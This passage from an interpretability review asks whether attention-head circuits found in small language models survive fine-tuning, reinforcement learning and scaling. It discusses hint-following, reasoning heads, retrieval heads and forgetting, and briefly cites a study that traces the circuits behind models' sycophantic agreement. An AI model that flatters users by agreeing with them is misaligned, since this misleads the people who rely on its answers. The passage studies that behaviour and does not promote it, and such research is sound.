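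Fine-tuning the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with hints, made it follow hints in chat format as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models, exchanging the attention patterns of six middle layers between the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning moved the hint effect in each checkpoint 61–73% of the way to its level in the other. Reinforcement learning did not change the effect in a 70-billion-parameter model, but it had altered that model's weights 45 times less than those of its 8B counterpart, so the model is a poor test of what happens at scale.

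*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* also concludes that Llama-3.1-8B has the relevant heads before instruction tuning. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051). Choosing the heads that are strongest after tuning exaggerates such a gap, because some will have ranked highly by chance.

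Training for long reasoning may change a model's heads more. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report that about two thirds of the heads in the original circuit stay active after a model trains on a stronger model's reasoning, and that many new heads join them. Disabling the new heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a maths contest, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion version, disabling the new heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Park and colleagues used different prompts to find the circuits before and after training, each in the style of the model's own answers, so some of the new heads may reflect the prompts rather than the training.

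Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct further on science questions and concluded, in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, that reinforcement learning preserves circuits better than supervised fine-tuning does. However, their circuits contain about half of the model's heads, so any two would overlap a great deal by chance. The table compares the overlaps with those expected between random sets of heads of the same size.

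| Source | Training | Heads kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | 52% | 46% |
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | The same, then reinforcement learning | 68% | 51% |
| *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* | From its preceding version to Qwen3-VL-8B | 79% (46 of 58) | 5% |
| *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* | From its preceding version to Gemma3-12B-IT | 87% (34 of 39) | 5% |

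Retrieval heads provide much better evidence that further training keeps heads in place. The two Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, one trained for reasoning and the other for coding, are consistent with this because their retrieval heads have much the same pattern. In the Rojas Nunez experiment, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning preserved barely more of the circuit than would be expected by chance.

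A head can also stay in a circuit while its connections change. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that fine-tuning on maths tasks changed the connections between components more than the components themselves. Checking whether a head has kept its attention pattern would not detect this change.

### Transfer or fresh analysis

One practical conclusion is to study small models carefully and apply the findings to larger ones. Small models take little compute to run, anyone can download them, and researchers can retrain them with new seeds. When companies keep their largest models private, outsiders can study only smaller ones. Studying small models first has produced useful hypotheses. Researchers knew what to look for in Haiku because they had already seen the two steps of induction in two-layer models.

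The other conclusion is to analyse each new model directly. Luger and colleagues have released the interface of their tool, HeadVis, with a demonstration that covers every head in Gemma 3 1B, and they suggest that users have Claude write the code to connect it to another model. Tools like this make it quick to survey heads, but explaining them still takes work. Luger and colleagues examine four heads in detail, but they only partly understand one and cannot completely describe another. Kamath and colleagues could not trace how Haiku computes its "correct answer" feature, because the inputs from other tokens passed through parts of the residual stream that their features did not capture. Their method also needs a dictionary of features for each model, with 10 million features for Haiku.

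Whether to reuse a finding or test it again depends on how closely the models are related. There is good evidence that retrieval heads carry over from a model to its fine-tuned versions, and a quick check of their attention scores would catch most failures. Within a family, results from Pythia give moderate support for transfer, at least for the broad steps of a task. Across families, the disagreements over IOI and numerical comparison are a reason to treat a finding as a hypothesis and test it again.

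Evidence from small models makes it very likely that a frontier model has induction heads. But small models are a poor guide to whether removing the heads behind a behaviour will disable it, or whether the model has another way of producing it. Such alternatives seem to become more common as models grow, and a small model may lack them.
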